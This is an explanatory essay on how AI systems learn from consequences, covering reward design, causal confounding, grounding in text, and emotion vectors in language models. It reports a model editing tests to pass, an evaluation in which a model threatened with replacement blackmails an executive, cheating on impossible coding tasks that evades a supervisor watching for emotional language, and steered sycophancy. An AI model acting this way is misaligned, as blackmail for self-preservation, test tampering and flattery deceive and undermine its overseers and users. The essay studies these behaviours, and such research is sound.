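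Sutskever does not think a value function is essential. He told Patel that a system could do all the same things without one, "just more slowly". On this view, a machine without anything like emotion would need more attempts but could end up with the same judgement. The extra attempts matter more in medicine, where a mistake may harm a patient, than in chess, where a program can easily play another game. Sutskever thinks a more basic problem is that models are much worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations. He compared them to a student who spends 10,000 hours on programming contests and becomes excellent at contests but not necessarily at programming.

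### Ratings and results

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning pioneers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue for letting machines learn from what happens to them. They object to training that relies on what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing its results. Someone who approves of a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging it, while someone who bakes the cake and reports how it tasted provides what they call a grounded reward. A health assistant could likewise learn from changes in a user's sleep and resting heart rate instead of from an expert's opinion of its advice.

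Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained on prejudgement cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. It may also inherit their mistakes. A system trained 5,000 years ago on the best human reasoning might have attributed physical events to spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected it. Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 human proofs. It then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks each step, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

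Silver and Sutton's essay makes an argument about the future, and its best examples come from games and mathematics, where software can check a result easily and exactly. Advice about health is harder to evaluate, because a user's resting heart rate might improve as a result of the assistant's advice or because the user changed jobs. Silver and Sutton accept that learning from the physical world takes as long as the world takes to respond, as in a drug trial.

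Even a grounded reward usually comes from somebody else's experience, as when the user eats the cake and the assistant receives a number. In this respect the assistant is a little like Darlene, although she saw first-hand the illnesses she learned from.

### Who chooses the reward

Schultz and colleagues noted that the designer's goals determine what counts as a reward or punishment for a machine, whereas the value of a reward to an animal depends partly on the animal's internal state. Juice, for example, is worth more to a thirsty monkey than to one that has just had a drink. A designer can make any event rewarding for a machine, even one unrelated to the purpose of the task.

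Designers usually reward something they can measure, and a system may find a way to raise the measurement without doing what the designer wanted. This is called reward hacking. Suppose a developer asks a model to repair faulty programs and gives it a reward of 1 whenever a program passes its tests. The model manages a real repair in three attempts out of ten. Occasionally, it changes the tests so that they pass regardless, which works nine times out of ten. The average rewards are

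real repair: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

changed tests: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Training will make the second approach more common because the training program strengthens whatever earned more reward, whether or not the model has any wish to cheat. Adding a value function would not help. It would learn to predict, accurately, that being able to edit the tests leads to high reward, and the model would probably learn the trick sooner. Hogarth's typhoid physician had a similar problem with misleading feedback.

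Silver and Sutton propose letting people correct the reward. A system would try to improve measurements such as heart rate or exam results, but the user's satisfaction would determine how it combined them, and signs of human concern would lead to changes. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another when someone exploits those goals, and admit that it offers no guarantee. One weakness is that users can only object to what they notice. In the programming example, a user who saw that all the tests had passed might be satisfied.

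Developers can make a related mistake when they choose what to train on. Sutskever suspects that companies design training tasks with published tests in mind because they want good results on release day. Patel replied that the human researchers may be the real reward hackers. Designing tasks this way could help explain why models do so well on tests and then make elementary mistakes in ordinary use.

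### Whether a penalty is a loss

The arithmetic of training gives little support to the idea that a system trained with penalties has something to lose. Suppose the two correct attempts in the earlier example score 0 and the six wrong ones score −1, instead of 1 and 0. The average falls from 0.25 to −0.75, but the correct attempts are still 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so the training program makes exactly the same changes to the weights. Scoring that seems to use only punishments therefore produces the same model as scoring that seems to use only rewards.

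Adding a constant to the reward can matter in other kinds of training. If a system loses a point for each extra step, for example, it will learn to finish quickly. But a negative reward alone does not show that anything bad has happened to the system. A thirsty monkey needs water whether the experimenter describes the juice as a reward or its absence as a punishment.

The timing is different too. In the training described here, the training program calculates the score after the attempt has finished and uses it to change the weights. The model doesn't normally read its score, and the process doesn't require it to register a loss at the time, as the monkey's neurons did when the juice didn't arrive.

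None of this rules out that a penalty could be a loss to a machine. Learning changes connections in the brain too, and people can still experience loss. But a teaching signal may be separable from the experience of something bad, even in animals. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports that artificially releasing dopamine in a part of the mouse brain that responds to threats strengthened links between situations and actions. The researchers detected no sign that the mice found this unpleasant, even when they used more stimulation than learning required.

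A critic that estimates the chance of success during a task is closer to Darlene's unease than a final score is, because it can detect trouble while there is still time to act. AlphaZero keeps its value estimate after training and uses it in every game. Developers of language models, however, often discard the critic after training, so any estimate of how a task is going must come from the model's own weights.

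## What written text carries of other people's experience

If a language model can estimate how badly a decision could turn out, much of that ability probably comes from pretraining. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text that describes an enormous number of outcomes, nearly all of which happened to others.

### How consequences get into writing

People write a great deal about what went wrong. Investigators trace a crash back to a loose bolt, parents warn other parents about a toy, and widowers describe their first year alone. To predict such text well, a model has to use knowledge of what leads to what. For example, a hospital report might mention that a baby's temperature fell all night, and a later sentence might begin "The blood culture showed". A model that gives the word "sepsis" a probability of 2% incurs a penalty of 3.9. One that has learned the link between falling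 temperatures and infection might give it 50%, for a penalty of 0.7. Training reduces this penalty, so it favours learning the link.

Models learn how much an outcome matters less directly, because the training penalty for a wrong prediction does not depend on it. But serious events change what people write afterwards. A burnt dinner may lead to a takeaway, while the death of a child may lead to a funeral, an inquest and the slow failure of a marriage. A model that treated the two events alike would be bad at predicting the pages that follow, so training favours representing the difference. This argument would lead us to expect emotion representations like those Anthropic's researchers found in one of its models.

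Two papers also offer more general support. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that models trained only to predict text organise concepts by their relationships to one another, in a structured and human-like way. *Language writ large* suggests that human language, in large enough quantities, contains constraints that partly explain how the models succeed without senses to connect words to things.

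### What people leave out

Some knowledge is never written down. Militello's nurses could describe some of the skills that textbooks lacked, but other knowledge is harder to put into words, such as how a swollen belly feels under the fingers.

People also write more about unusual events than ordinary ones. Suppose babies' temperatures drift down on 1,000 nights, and 50 of them end in infection. Nurses later write about half of the infections and about one in fifty of the nights when nothing happened. A reader would find 25 accounts that end in infection and 19 that do not, and might conclude that a falling temperature means infection 57% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. People who learn from their own small samples tend instead to treat rare outcomes as rarer than they are. Hospital charts include the uneventful nights, but they are confidential, so they probably make up little of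 a model's training text.

### Records of other people's choices

Even complete records can mislead a reader who did not make the choices in them. Imagine 1,000 patients with the same infection, 200 of them severely ill and 800 mildly ill. A drug reduces deaths in both groups, but doctors give it mainly to the severely ill. These numbers are purely illustrative:

| | Got the drug | Died | Did not get it | Died |
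|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 180 | 54 (30%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 20 | 1 (5%) | 780 | 78 (10%) |
| Everyone | 200 | 55 (27.5%) | 800 | 88 (11%) |

Anyone who knows only which patients got the drug and which died will associate the drug with death. A prescription does predict a higher risk of death, because nine in ten of the patients who got the drug were severely ill.

The association misleads someone who has to decide whether to prescribe. If all 1,000 patients got the drug, the share who died would be

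0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

and if none of them got it,

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

Giving everyone the drug would therefore save 80 lives compared with giving it to no one. Statisticians write the chance of death among people who happened to get the drug as P(death | drug), which is 27.5% here. They write the chance of death under an intervention that gives everyone the drug as P(death | do(drug)), which is 10%. The two differ because severity affects both who gets the drug and who dies, which makes severity a confounder.

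If the records mention severity, a careful reader can compare patients who were equally ill, as the rows of the table do. But a reader can't allow for reasons that nobody wrote down. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics because a baby "just looked funny" may record only the prescription, so only the doctor can take that reason into account when thinking about the result. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the drug at random, so who gets it doesn't depend on how ill they are.

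### When a model takes its own choice as evidence

A system that has learned to predict what experts do runs into another problem when it starts to act, because it treats its own guesses as an expert's informed choices. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records that leave out what the expert knew learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the real chance is 50%.

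Ortega and colleagues also describe a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which is best, but pulls it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that imitates the expert begins by giving every arm a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own pull as though the expert had made it, the chance it gives to arm 3 becomes

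(0.6 × 0.25) ÷ (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 33%

so it thinks better of the arm after a failure than it did at the start. If it ignores the pull and learns only from the result, it gets

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) ≈ 8%

Each method has three example games of 20 pulls. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three games. In one of these, it pulled the same arm 19 times and won only five of its 20 pulls. When it learned only from the results, it ended up pulling mostly the best arm in all three games.

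A language model's actions are the words it writes, which sit in the context window next to the user's. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that offers cheeseburgers, accepts a correction that the menu is tacos, and then offers cheeseburgers again. They expect the problem to be small when the model has plenty of information about the situation, such as a full patient chart. Otherwise, more records of experts will not solve it. An expert has to show, during training, what they would have done at each point the model reaches through its own choices. Reinforcement learning may also help, because it corrects a model based on the consequences of its own actions.

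### Learning to experiment by reading

Much written text reports experiments rather than ordinary practice, and someone who only reads about a randomised trial still learns the result of an intervention. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, and also ask whether a system could learn from records how to run its own experiments.

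Researchers trained a network to copy an expert who worked with five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. The expert changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to raise one chosen variable as far as possible. The links between the variables changed from one episode to the next, but in the training records D never affected E. In the test, the main influence on E ran through D. The network changed each variable in turn, found the new link and achieved close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. However, it needed to intervene during the test, because observing the variables was not enough.

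Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text, on finding out by experiment whether an object's colour, shape or texture earned a reward. They showed the model four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features, then a case in which the answer was the third. It could solve this case only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

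Explanations also helped with confounding. In another experiment, a smaller network learned from records in which the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture together, so the rewards alone could not show which feature mattered. Researchers also trained it to predict explanations that mentioned only one of the three. When the features no longer coincided, the network chose objects by the feature the explanations had mentioned. A system may therefore learn much more from a medical record that gives the reason for a prescription than from one that only lists it.

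A model that had read about randomised trials could propose one for the drug, even if hospital records had misled it about whether the drug works. It would still need somebody to run the trial, or permission to act. Lampinen and colleagues used only a few variables. They do not claim that learning from text is as good as learning by acting, and they expect systems that do both to develop more robust strategies.

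### How closely models match human ratings

The closest measurement of what text carries concerns single words, not decisions. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and people rated about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 raters and the other with 3,500. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM, trained on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini, trained on text and images. Each model rated the words four times on 18 scales.

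Seven scales covered general qualities, such as whether a word stands for something good or bad, how exciting it is and how easy it is to picture. Six measured how much people experience the thing through each sense, including interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. The other five measured how much they experience it by moving the legs, hands or other parts of the body.

People also disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with a person less than two people agreed with each other. They tested four models, so they made four comparisons for each scale.

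| Kind of scale | Comparisons | No clear evidence that the model agreed less well |
|---|---|---|
| General qualities | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six of the successes on the senses and movement. Even GPT-3.5's ratings of whether a word stands for something good or bad had a correlation of 0.90 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. This scale is the closest to the question of consequences, and text alone was nearly enough to reproduce people's ratings on it. But knowing that people rate "infection" as bad is much easier than judging how bad a particular infection will be.

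Movement was the weakest area. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, an earlier analysis by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), reports correlations of only 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4 on the scale for feet and legs. The researchers say this may be because people seldom describe movements in words, or because knowledge of movement depends on having moved.

Images seem to help. The more closely a scale was related to vision, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and this relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement across the scales. The figure for Gemini and PaLM was 26%. GPT-4 also did better on touch, a sense it has no input from. But the companies disclose little about how their models differ, so images may not explain all of the improvement. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

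Some of what the models lacked may have been missing from their training text. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that further training on some of the human ratings made models substantially better at predicting the rest. This suggests that at least some bodily knowledge can be put into words, though a model that predicts the ratings may still lack the skill of moving.

The models in the main comparison date from 2023 and early 2024, but newer ones still differ from people on a less guided task. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 models to list what came to mind for abstract concepts, a task psychologists had earlier given to people. It found a large and consistent gap between the models' answers and people's. Models may therefore know how people would rate an experience but use that knowledge only when asked for it.

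### What people born blind learn from language

The philosopher John Locke thought that a person born blind could learn facts about colour but would not really understand them. Later research suggests that language teaches blind people more than he expected. Blind and sighted adults give almost the same answers about which visual words, such as "sparkle" and "glimpse", are similar in meaning, according to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many people born blind also share associations such as red with hot and blue with cold.

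Blind people seem to reason about colour as well as recall memorised facts about it. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that fewer blind than sighted participants said bananas were yellow, but both groups reasoned in similar ways about the colours of unfamiliar objects. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* describes a study in which researchers asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Some of the objects, such as a book of fairy tales, work better if they are colourful, while others, such as painkillers, do not. Someone who knows what an object is for can work out the answer without having seen or read about its colours.

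Blind and sighted people's knowledge also differs. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which both groups knew that elephants are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. They had the information but did not treat it as important for this task. A model that has read about a danger could similarly have the information without giving it much weight.

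Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, argued that if blind people knew what animals look like mainly by remembering what sighted people had told them, they should know most about colour, which is easy to put into words. Instead, blind and sighted people disagreed most about colour. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied that sighted people's language does not help with the typical colours of animals. If they are right, a learner who depended on language should do badly on colour. People have little reason to mention what everyone can see, so a feature can be easy to describe and still be hard to learn from text.

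The comparison with language models is limited because blind people lack only one sense, and they can ask questions and handle objects. They also need far less language than the models do. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. The blindness studies show that language can make up for much of one missing sense, but not whether it could make up for all of them at once.

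### The octopus and the bear

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story to argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk well. Then the other islander asks about building a catapult for coconuts, and later asks how to fight off an attacking bear with some sticks.

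*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, explains why Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, a bear or anything like them, so it can only send vague replies that sound likely. Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model, prompts about the bear attack and some simple arithmetic, and it did not produce correct or useful answers.

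Current models can give sensible advice about bears and do far harder arithmetic, and other examples of what models cannot do have also gone out of date quickly. Two researchers write in The Conversation that GPT-3 preferred a stone to a paper map for fanning hot coals, and a hamburger bun to a paper wrapper for covering one's hair. GPT-4 got both questions right. The researchers then found a question it got wrong. For holding water, it chose a cup with the bottom cut off over a light bulb with the bottom cut off. They take this as a sign that models still do not understand how people use objects, but one model's failure is poor evidence of what later models will do.

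The test was also unfair to the octopus, which had read only the messages of two people who had presumably never discussed bears. A language model has read advice from park rangers and accounts by people who survived bear attacks. A harder test for it would be an emergency that nobody has described, or one that depends on how a body moves. Even if a current model passed, it would be hard to tell how much of its success came from text, because many models have also learned from images and from the results of their own attempts.

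Bender and Koller's main claim was about meaning, and a good answer about bears does not refute it. *To Dissect an Octopus* treats the bear and the catapult as illustrations of that claim rather than tests. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* presents it as an open question how much people's own grasp of meaning depends on contact with the world. But someone facing a bear mainly needs advice that works, and whether a model can give it depends partly on how much other people have written about surviving a bear encounter.

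## Emotion representations inside language models, and what they change

If a language model learns from human writing how much outcomes matter to people, that knowledge might influence its own choices. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for internal representations of emotion in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested whether they affect what the model does.

### Finding an emotion vector

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activity, and unlike the weights, they change with the text. An emotion vector is a direction in this activity that corresponds to an emotion concept.

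The researchers began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding". For each word, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or an eviction notice, or 1,200 stories per emotion. The researchers told the model not to use the emotion word or its synonyms, so a story about desperation had to convey it through what the character did, said and thought.

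The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should have been apparent. They averaged the activity over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across emotions:

vector for "desperate" = average activity on desperate stories − average activity across all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short and about people. To remove irrelevant differences as well, the researchers recorded activity on emotionally neutral conversations, found the main ways it varied, and took these out of the vectors.

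This method would produce a vector for almost any word that a model can write stories about, including "hungry", so the researchers needed to check the vectors. Across a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active on passages about the matching emotion. In another check, the user's message mentioned taking a dose of a painkiller, and the researchers changed only the number. Sofroniew and colleagues report that as the dose rose towards life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector became less active.

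In another version, the user felt great, had no pain left and wanted more tablets. The "terrified" vector was more active at a dose of 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, although the user expressed no fear. The difference appeared only in later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message. Like Darlene's unease, the signal responded to what might happen next, and it came before the model replied.

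The vectors also form a pattern that psychologists would recognise. Their main axis runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant 45 of the emotions are. The researchers don't find this surprising, because a much simpler program might extract the same pattern from the words alone. The pattern shows that the model has learned how emotions relate to one another, but not that it uses them to make choices.

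### Steering the model's preferences

The researchers used steering to test whether the vectors affect choices. Steering means adding an emotion vector to the model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model runs.

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess, with higher ratings for activities the model chose more often. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583.

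Next they measured how strongly the emotion vectors activated as the model read each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the ratings at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. But the top-rated activity, openly admitting uncertainty, barely activated "blissful", while working on something boring activated it more than most activities did, despite a low rating.

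The researchers then steered the model with each of 35 vectors as it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. If the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, raising one's rating by 212 points would make the model choose it about 77% of the time, and lowering it by 303 points would reduce that to about 15%. Vectors that were associated with higher ratings before steering tended to raise ratings, and those associated with lower ratings tended to lower them.

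However, the steering was strong. At the strength used, 0.5, the added vector was half as large as the model's typical internal activity. When the researchers steered the model at 0.3 and asked it to describe the activities, it called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the change in ratings may therefore have come from the model losing track of what the activity was. But confusion alone would not explain why pleasant emotions generally raised the ratings and unpleasant ones lowered them.

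### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The next experiments used much weaker steering and looked at more consequential behaviour. In one, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model, because the released version recognises this test so readily that it doesn't blackmail anyone. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive 22% of the time.

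In the other experiment, the model faced seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. It could admit this or cheat to pass them, which is a form of reward hacking.

| Steering | Blackmail (strength 0.05) | Cheating (strength 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | about 70% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | about 5% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | about 10% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | about 65% |

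One programming task was to add up 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than the standard method allows. In a run without steering, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed, and less active once a cheat passed the tests. Like a critic during training, this vector seems to carry some information about how a task is going.

The model cheated on this task 30% of the time without steering, and every time when steered towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05. In one run it noticed that most of the test lists rose in equal steps. It wrote a program that checked the first ten numbers in a list and then used a formula for the total, which would give a wrong answer if the pattern broke later. Its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation. Steering away from "calm" also led to cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters.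 A supervisor who looked only for emotional language would have missed the cheating in the earlier run.

Other emotions had less predictable effects. Increasing anger slightly made the model blackmail more often, but increasing it a lot made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it with no leverage. Reducing nervousness made it blackmail more often and express fewer moral doubts. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant.

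The researchers also tested sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased it, while steering away from them reduced it but made the model harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model asked how many paintings had *not* come true and suggested a dated test with a witness. When steered towards "loving", it suggested that the user might be "painting with extraordinary intuition".

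Strengthening the "calm" vector therefore made the model less likely to cheat but more likely to flatter. Similarly, the patients studied by Shiv and colleagues reacted weakly to losses, which helped them in the coin game and may have hurt them in the card game. An emotion vector can influence a decision without improving it, and the right strength depends on the situation.

Steering experiments also don't show how much the vectors contribute when nobody interferes. Subtracting the "desperate" vector can push the model's activity towards the opposite extreme instead of only removing the signal. A better test is to delete the vector. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a study by Gilg and colleagues that did this with a vector for preferences between tasks. Adding the vector could make a model choose a task it would otherwise have avoided, but deleting it left the model's ordinary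 choices almost unchanged, so the model evidently had other ways to reach them. Steering had no effect in a larger model tested in the same study.

### No lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. The vectors can reflect the user's emotion while the model reads a message, the assistant's as it replies, and a character's if the reply contains a story. Someone who has just had terrible news will probably still be sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the study found no similarly persistent emotional state in Claude's activity.

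In a separate attempt to find a lasting emotional state, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise a speaker's emotion from the model's activity, even when the speaker was hiding the emotion or talking about something else. With 15 emotions to choose from, it was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of scene, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, and the researchers suspect it had learned quirks of their examples.

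A model may not need a lasting state within a single conversation, because it can use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens and reconstruct the relevant emotion when needed. The researchers also acknowledge that a lasting state might exist in a form their methods miss. They stress that none of their results show that the model feels anything.

The vectors seem to come mostly from pretraining, since their activity was largely similar before and after post-training. Post-training did make "brooding" and "gloomy" more active in the assistant's replies, and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. Claude's version of fear therefore probably comes much more from people's writing than from anything that has happened to Claude.

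Once a conversation is over, this activity has no effect on the next one unless someone has stored the pattern and puts it back.

### Putting a stored emotion back

Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, tried this with Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-weight Google model that runs on a home computer's graphics card. Glover used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity into recognisable features. Of the 16,384 features in a late layer, 310 responded strongly to passages about emotions such as grief and joy but hardly at all to neutral passages.

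When the model reads about an experience, Glover's software stores two records. One comes from an early layer and captures what kind of situation it was. The other comes from the late layer and contains the 50 features that most distinguish this experience from others, which Glover calls its echo. When a later situation resembles the first record, the software adds the echo to the model's activity at every token:

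new activity = old activity + α × (typical size of activity ÷ size of echo) × echo

The number α sets the strength. At 0.20, the added echo is a fifth as large as the model's typical activity.

Glover based the main test on the Iowa Gambling Task, but the model drew no cards and learned nothing during the test. It chose once between a blue path, where earlier travellers had suffered injuries and delays, and a red path, where they had arrived safely. The model strongly favours blue and whichever option comes first, which makes the choice harder. Each of the four conditions had 40 valid answers.

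| What the model had | Chose the good path |
|---|---|
| No memory | 20% |
| Echo alone | 22% |
| Written memory alone | 52% |
| Written memory and echo | 80% |

The echo alone made almost no difference, but adding it to the written memory raised the number of good choices from 21 to 32 out of 40. Glover compares the model that had only the written memory to Damasio's patients, who could know which decks were bad and still draw from them. On this view, the echo helps the model act on what it already knows to avoid.

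The echo may have made the written warning more persuasive, but the results for each order of the options suggest that it may just have disrupted the model's biases enough for the warning to work. When the blue path came first, the model chose well 10% of the time with the written memory alone and 70% with the echo added. Each order had 20 answers, so the totals imply that when the red path came first, the rates were about 95% and 90%. All of the improvement came from the blue-first cases, where the model's two biases both favoured the wrong answer. The echo alone did not overcome those biases, but any disturbance of the same size might have done so in combination with the warning.

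Glover could have tested this by adding a random pattern of equal strength alongside the written memory, but did not in the decision task. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes how to make random vectors for use with steering vectors for positive and negative feeling.

Glover also chose the strength by trying values from 0.01 to 0.30 on the same task. Values below 0.15 had little effect, but at 0.20 good choices rose from 15% to 67%, and Glover used that value in the main comparison. A strength chosen this way will tend to look better on the original task than on a new one. At 0.20, about half of the responses drifted into unrelated stories, and Glover counted only valid answers. If the echo disrupted some kinds of answer more than others, the percentage of good choices among the valid answers would be misleading.

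In a second experiment, the model read about a robbery, a dog bite and a fall through a rotten floor in an abandoned warehouse district, and about pleasant events in a sunny market. It then continued stories that began in places with varying similarity to the warehouses. Another company's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated how threatening each continuation was without being told the condition. With no memory, the threat rating rose by 0.56 points for each step in similarity. It rose by 0.80 with the echo, 1.20 with the written memory and 1.13 with both. The echo had some effect by itself but added nothing to the written memory, the reverse of what happened with the two paths. Glover concludes that emotion plays different roles in the two tasks, but the experiments also used different strengths, and both experiments were small.

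Glover tested whether a stored internal state adds anything to a written record of the same events. The result is promising but weak evidence that it can. Neither experiment involved lived outcomes in the ordinary sense, because the model had only read about the warehouse, and the injuries in the decision task had happened to other travellers. Glover is the only human author, and an instance of Claude Opus named Stokes helped with the design, code, analysis and writing, so replication by another group is especially important. A good replication would use a larger model, fix the strength in advance, include random patterns and count every response.

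Even if the method works, it could produce bad habits. Glover warns that after one disastrous software release, an agent might avoid all releases, much as people in the hot stove example gave up on the better option. Someone could also plant emotionally charged experiences to manipulate the system's later behavior.

### Evidence from other models

Outside researchers cannot repeat the Anthropic experiments on Claude, because the company does not release its weights. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports tests on models that anyone can download. Steering with emotion vectors changed behaviour at every size tested, from 124 million weights to 3 billion. But Anthropic's basic method of averaging and subtracting, applied to the models' raw activity, did not arrange emotions from unpleasant to pleasant in any of them. Steering also had odd side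 effects, such as making a Qwen model produce Chinese text. So far, the finding that these vectors influence behaviour has held up better than the finding that emotions are arranged by pleasantness.

In a study Williams describes, Han and colleagues started with rewards instead of emotion words. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to move through a maze of emoji tiles. One emoji earned a reward and another a penalty, and they chose emoji with no obvious good or bad associations. They then averaged the model's activity on routes that ended at the penalty tile and subtracted the average for other routes.

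The resulting vector was also associated with failure on unrelated maths problems. Adding it made the model refuse more requests, express less confidence in its answers and repeatedly interrupt its reasoning with doubts. Adding the vector had the same effects on a copy of the model never trained on the maze. Han and colleagues infer that the model already had a signal for how well things are going, and that the training linked the maze tiles to it.

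This is perhaps the closest parallel so far to a somatic marker. A signal that probably came from pretraining became linked to an arbitrary symbol through the model's own rewards and penalties, much as the scolded girl's distress became linked to a rolling ball. But the signal only partly resembled the unpleasant-to-pleasant axis of emotion vectors, with a similarity of 0.12 between the two directions, where 1 would mean they were identical.

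### Whether "emotion" is the right word

Anthropic's researchers supplied the 171 emotion words, so their method was bound to label the vectors with human emotions. The "desperate" vector makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, as well as "desperate". Another researcher might have described it as a signal that time is short and ordinary methods have failed. That description would also predict more cheating on an impossible task, without implying an emotion.

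In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the emotion psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that the vectors represent the meanings of emotion words, not emotional states. They point out that brain scans have found no consistent pattern for each human emotion. Fear looks different from one person to another and from one occasion to the next, so a single stable "fear" vector seems to them more like a dictionary entry. However, a stable vector doesn't rule out variable episodes, because averaging over 1,200 stories brings out what the stories have in common even if the model's activity varied a great deal between them.

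A stronger objection, from Goldenberg and Gross, is that an emotion reorganises how a person thinks. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last as long as the fear does. They argue that the vectors only change what Claude writes, as any other information in the text would, and that the network performs the same sequence of calculations whatever the emotion.

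The Anthropic study did not measure attention or speed, so it does not rule out changes in either. A model can also write more or fewer steps of reasoning, even if the calculation for each token has a fixed structure. The repeated self-doubt that Han and colleagues produced looks like a change in how a model works through a problem as well as in its tone. Goldenberg and Gross would accept evidence of a sustained change across several kinds of processing, and do not require a body or conscious feeling. Researchers could look for such a change by checking whether steering a model towards "afraid" concentrates the model's attention on fewer parts of a text.

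Williams also questions whose emotion the vectors represent. Claude uses the same vectors for its own character, the user and people in stories. An actor can keep track of a character's pain without being in pain, and a chess player can calmly notice that a game is going badly. The signals in these studies might be judgements, preferences or beliefs about someone else's feelings. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that human writing contains the relationships between fear, anger, joy and shame, so a model could learn them without having an emotional life.

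Sofroniew and colleagues agree with much of this. They say the vectors probably come from learning to model characters, and they list the lack of a single first-person perspective among the differences from human emotion. They would probably reply that the model does its work by playing a character, so its representation of what that character feels affects what the model does. They compare the model to a method actor. They also argue that calling a model "desperate" describes a measurable pattern with known effects, and that researchers who avoid all such words may miss important behaviour.

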